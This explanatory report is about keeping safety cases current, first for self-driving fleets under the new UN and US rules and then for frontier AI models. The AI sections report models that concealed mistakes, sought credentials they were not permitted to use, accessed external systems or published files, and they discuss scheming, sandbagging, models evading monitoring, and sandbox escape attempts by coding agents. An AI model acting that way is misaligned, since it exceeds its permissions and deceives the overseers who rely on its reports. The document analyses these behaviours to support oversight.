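Koopman therefore treats acceptable safety as a set of separate constraints. A fleet should do no more harm on average than comparable human drivers, obey traffic rules, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. Good results on one constraint can't make up for failure on another. In a safety case, each constraint would be a claim with its own indicator, so the school-bus violations would count against the cars whatever their crash rate.

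With enough data, someone can always find a category in which the fleet looks worse than human drivers. If analysts test 40 categories at the usual 5% level, they should expect two to look worse by chance, even if the fleet is no worse in any of them. They therefore need to name the categories in advance or confirm a suspicious pattern on later data.

The other difficulty is moral. If a fleet does prevent many deaths, keeping it off the road until it meets every constraint also leads to deaths, and those victims are harder to identify. Koopman doesn't demand perfection, and he wants the people affected to have a say in setting the thresholds, but he doesn't say how to settle disagreements among them.

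A company seldom has to choose between running the whole fleet and stopping it. If the hot spot is a particular kind of street or time of day, the company can withdraw its cars from those streets or hours and keep most of the benefit. Finding the hot spot requires detailed data, like the breakdown of crashes by road, weather and type of victim that Scanlon and colleagues call for. The average is still needed to find out whether the cars do more good than harm overall.

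### What the UN regulation requires

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as Japan and those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries including the United States, China and Canada. It takes effect in each country only through domestic rules.

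Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and procedures than on tests with a pass mark, as the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, summarize the main duties. The manufacturer must:

- submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver";
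- maintain a safety management system, meaning the organisation's procedures and responsibilities for finding, judging and reducing risk, and have it audited;
- report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD, so regulators would hear of some problems before anyone was hurt. The rules are also written on the assumption that a car's software does not learn and change its driving behaviour on the road. That helps keep a safety case current, because the manufacturer at least knows which software version it has to describe.

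The benchmark remains open to interpretation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver drives. Britain proposed guidance that would have the manufacturer explain how it applies the concept and would allow more than one method. UL 4600 similarly leaves the safety case to define acceptable risk, but under No. 185 an approval authority must accept the manufacturer's interpretation before the vehicle goes on sale.

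Sandhu and colleagues expect the global technical regulation to enter into force about a month after formal notification, but No. 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, No. 185 will enter into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date.

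### Whether monitoring must change the safety case

A manufacturer could monitor its cars, report every event on time and still leave its safety case unchanged. Documents related to the new rules suggest that regulators have not fully prevented this.

In May 2026, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance on the regulation's provision for continuous improvement. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers would analyse every occurrence after deployment but would not always have to take corrective action. They could also close an occurrence without making every correction they had identified, after weighing the consequences and the effect of making a change.

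If an event contradicts an assumption in the safety case, somebody should correct the assumption even when the car needs no new software. Leaving the driving software alone can be reasonable, because a change can create new faults and an engineer who responds to every odd event may make the cars worse.

The Commission returned to the subject in October, proposing amendments that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, include leading safety performance indicators and "explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and approval review". The proposal suggests that the adopted text does not fully spell out those links. The quoted wording covers review of the approval, but a duty to revise the safety case itself would need to be equally explicit. The working group plans to have draft amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, also according to GlobalAutoRegs.

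The Commission has begun to test possible indicators on recorded drives containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving. This means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is promising, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that even a good measure can produce mostly false alarms. People also drove the vehicles in these recordings, and the warning signs in their driving may not apply to vehicles driven by computers.

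### Rules in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must set objective performance requirements. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the United States' position are expected to start a domestic process to adopt some or all of the global regulation. A country that finds it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

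NHTSA has started updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment. It is accepting comments until July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes how the agency has also been looking for rules to remove in 2026.

| Rules | Legal force | Safety case | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Needed to conform; the assessor may work for the company | SPIs attached to claims |
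| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding on countries that apply it, once in force | Submitted for approval | Audited safety management, event reports and yearly data |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on each country's own rules | Same general approach | Same general approach |
| Existing US federal rules | Binding | Not required | Crash reports, and recalls for safety defects |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global regulation and accepts safety cases in principle, but it opposes government review of them before deployment. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess them in the depth proposed in the draft, and that heavy documentation could slow the updates that make cars safer. It would rather have the regulator audit documents and focus on what happens on the road.

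It also raises the concern that plaintiffs could obtain a manufacturer's safety case and incident analyses and use them as admissions. This is a serious problem for field feedback, because the method requires engineers to record when a claim has proved false, and that record may be the best evidence against the company in court. Legal protection for internal analyses would encourage candour, but it could also stop injured people from finding out what the company knew, and after Cruise's report it is hard to ask the public to rely on candour alone.

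A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), would require safety cases under federal law. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects that companies would not routinely have to submit them to the regulator, NHTSA. If NHTSA had to request each safety case, it would probably do so most often after a serious crash. Regular submission would give it dated versions to compare with the crash record, showing whether a company had changed its argument when the evidence changed. NHTSA would still need enough engineers to read the submissions.

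## Proposals to keep safety cases for AI systems current

Developers also frequently update the AI models behind chatbots and coding agents, and people use these models for far more purposes than they use a robotaxi for. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers write safety cases for the most capable models before major decisions such as release. They expected early safety cases to rest on inability, meaning that a model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

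They treated the safety case as a living document and cited Koopman for the advice to track risk indicators after release. For example, if a safety case includes an estimate of how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer should measure how often it does so in real use. The developer would update the safety case at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around a model's refusals). Their sample safety case also expires once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, which includes a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. They only sketched these ideas, leaving the question of when and how to update to later research, and suggested that there might be lessons to learn from self-driving cars.

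### Comparing each version with the last

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template for updates, which they call the "continuous-evolution pattern". Its main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by showing that:

- engineers followed a formal procedure for making the change and can reverse it;
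- the new version does no worse than the previous one on safety benchmarks;
- the SPIs stay within bounds that the developer declared in advance, with thresholds that raise an alert.

The developer also keeps test reports, incident trends and release approvals, all with timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, much as UL 4600 requires for SPI data. Lee and colleagues use the term SPI and credit Cârlan and colleagues with linking safety claims about frontier AI to live metrics. But Lee and colleagues' template names no SPIs and gives no numbers, and their case study, an AI reviewer of government tenders, tests a different pattern.

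The comparison between versions requires "no statistically significant degradation", which is a weak test. Suppose the old version behaves unsafely in 10 of 1,000 tests and the new one in 18. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so the new version passes despite having 80% more failures. Running fewer tests would make it even easier to pass, which gives the developer an incentive to test less.

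For another pattern, Lee and colleagues use a stricter non-inferiority test, which requires the developer to show that any deterioration is smaller than a stated margin. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in failures extends to about 1.8 percentage points, so the new version would fail the test if the margin were half a point.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate by 5%, the last version fails 63% more often than the original, although no single comparison is likely to detect the change. Fixed bounds on the SPIs would catch this, as long as the developer doesn't move them.

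A company that builds its product on another firm's model may not know when the model has been updated, because the supplier can change it without notice. The company's own safety performance indicators (SPIs) may then be the first sign that its safety case describes an older model.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and its situation. Google DeepMind's tests suggested it lacked these abilities.

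*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim at the start and inviting comments on a draft near the end. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

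Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers call this boundary informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. A review that started on the day of publication and took as long as theirs would have ended with only one month left. An outside team could avoid repeating the whole review for every model by agreeing in advance on what would invalidate the safety case.

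A more serious problem is that the safety case relies on the system lacking capabilities that AI developers work to increase. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and customers also want the creativity and planning that stealth draws on and the understanding of other minds that deception draws on. Engineers who update a car don't normally set out to make one of its safety claims false, but an inability argument tends to get weaker as the product gets better. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the developer to explain why the argument should remain valid as the system becomes more capable and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

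The reviewers also list events that should trigger a reassessment, including model updates, sudden gains in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. Between reassessments, the developer should collect reports of anomalous behaviour and near misses, along with changes in test results. Engineers would use these to revise the list of hazards and the estimate of remaining risk. The reviewers base this advice on practice in aviation, rail and nuclear energy, so its similarity to UL 4600 probably comes more from a shared tradition than from direct borrowing.

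### What AI companies have committed to

OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns from rewards for its results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and cites aviation and nuclear power as examples. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release.

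Other commitments depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe risks under Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that this second framework requires updates when capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk, and a formal review of the framework itself at least every 12 months.

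| Event or date | What OpenAI requires or promises |
| --- | --- |
| A frontier training run is due to continue | Structured safety documentation, which OpenAI says should be required |
| A model moves to staff use or public release | A review |
| A model reaches the High or Critical threshold | Stronger safeguards |
| Capabilities change materially or integrations raise risk | Updates, as Blockport reports |
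| Twelve months pass | A review of the company-wide framework, as Blockport reports |

A capability threshold can work like a leading indicator. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evidence and tests had put Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. Any safety argument that assumed Astra was less capable was then out of date, and the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

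An SPI detects the failure of a specific claim during use, but none of the events in the table is such a failure. The annual review concerns a policy for all of the company's models and could leave the safety case for any one of them unchanged.

In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules, which it admitted were outdated (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). This is field feedback, but it followed a serious incident. With a safety performance indicator (SPI), the company would have decided beforehand how much misbehaviour should trigger a pause.

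In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on the public internet. The oldest dated from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the reporting procedure that the company announced at the same time. Any employee can report a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. These deadlines apply to disclosure, so, as with the UN vehicle rules, a company could report every incident on time without updating its safety case.

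Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues cite these reviews as the closest work to their own. The second report covers a named model, so for a later model Anthropic needs either a new report or an argument that the old one still applies. A series of dated reports also lets outsiders see how the argument changes. But publishing a report for each model doesn't in itself oblige a company to reopen a report when an incident contradicts it.

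### An example with a coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision. The agent's safety case claims that it acts only within the permissions its user has granted. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks and records any attempt to exceed those permissions. It completes 10,000 tasks a week.

| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
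| --- | --- | --- |
| What engineers count | Blocked attempts to exceed permissions | Confirmed actions outside permissions |
| Budget | 1 per 1,000 tasks, or 10 a week | None |
| Threshold | 20 in a week | 1 |
| First response | Restrict the tools involved and investigate | Stop the affected agents and close the gap |

As with the missed pedestrians, 20 events against a budget of 10 are unlikely to be due to chance unless they come in clusters. A violation refutes the supporting claim that the agent rarely tries to escape the sandbox, but it doesn't mean that the agent has escaped. Similarly, daily emergency braking refutes the claim that a car keeps a safe distance.

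The lagging indicator has a threshold of one because, unlike a chance collision, a gap in a sandbox stays open to every copy of the agent until somebody closes it.

Engineers also need to know how reliable the sandbox is. To show with 95% confidence that it lets through no more than one attempt in 1,000, they need about 3,000 attempts without a breach. At ten attempts a week, that would take nearly six years. They can reach that number sooner by staging attempts, though the agent may find routes they did not think of.

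The choice of denominator can change the result. If the agent makes attempts at a constant hourly rate and users start giving it tasks four times as long, attempts per task will quadruple even though the agent hasn't changed. Adding 10,000 tasks that need no special access would halve the rate. A better denominator is the number of tasks in which the agent reached the limit of its permissions, just as engineers need to know how many stopped school buses a robotaxi encountered.

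The sandbox records what it blocks, so the leading indicator is fairly easy to measure, but a breach through an overlooked route may leave no record there. The engineers can't rely on the agent's own account either, because OpenAI's models have concealed mistakes. They have to check the logs of the systems the agent could have reached.

After a violation, the engineers trace the cause, as they did for the car's late stops. In the meantime, they can go back to the previous model version. Once they have a repair, they can replay the earlier incidents with it in place. OpenAI did this with a small set of internal cases, and its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company judged the actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. A replay only shows whether the repair works on known failures, so the engineers still have to watch the indicator afterwards.

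They may find instead that the permissions were too narrow for legitimate work. Widening them would reduce blocked attempts but allow the agent to do more damage, so the company would need new evidence first, as it would before loosening a threshold.

### How well the method transfers from vehicles

General AI use has no unit of exposure to risk comparable to kilometres driven, a crude measure that researchers can at least adjust for dangerous streets. One task may be a request for a recipe and the next a week of work on a bank's software, and there is often no human record to compare them with. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model in open-ended use, and they suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications. That would also make measurement easier, because engineers can count events specific to an application,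 such as how often a coding agent reaches the limit of its permissions.

A catastrophe can't serve as a lagging indicator. One sample objective from Buhl and colleagues limits the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in 10 million per year. By the same arithmetic as for traffic deaths, experience alone could support that claim only after some 30 million years without such an event. Engineers also can't calibrate their leading indicators against catastrophes the way UL 4600 recommends calibrating them against crashes.

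Engineers can study near misses instead. If three barriers stand between an agent and serious harm, they can measure how often each one fails. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would fail together once in a billion. But the barriers may not be independent. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee them, so a single fault could weaken several barriers.

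In 2012, a faulty deployment of ordinary software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues use this case to dispute Google DeepMind's premise that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm. A weekly review of SPIs can't stop a loss this fast, so automatic controls have to stop it, and SPIs can show whether those controls work.

Unlike most road users, people who want to misuse a model actively look for its weaknesses. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of requests for dangerous help. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of at least one success, and others can then copy the wording that worked. Last month's refusal rate is a poor guide to next month's, so a new jailbreak should trigger a review even if it has barely affected the average refusal rate.

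Unlike a car's stopping distance, a model's behaviour may change when it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for not ruling out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. They add that tests for stealth will be useful only for a limited time, since a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat them. This makes data from real use especially valuable, but a model that can recognise a test may also recognise monitoring. A fall in recorded violations could mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at avoiding detection. Engineers therefore also need other evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings.

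Staged release limits harm while engineers gather data. OpenAI follows this approach when it moves from sandboxed research to staff use and then public release. Common failures should appear early, but a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Staff are also less likely than outsiders to attack the system, so a clean record in internal use is better evidence that an agent respects its permissions than that it resists misuse.

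Expiry conditions can help with failures that no indicator detects. The developer agrees in advance to stop relying on a safety case after a certain date, model change or gain in capability, even if nothing has gone wrong. It makes sense to set both a date and a capability limit, because the date may come too late if the model improves quickly, and the limit depends on tests that the model might deliberately fail. A developer could still weaken the condition by repeatedly extending the date, so each extension should require new evidence. If that evidence isn't ready in time, the developer should restrict or withdraw the model.
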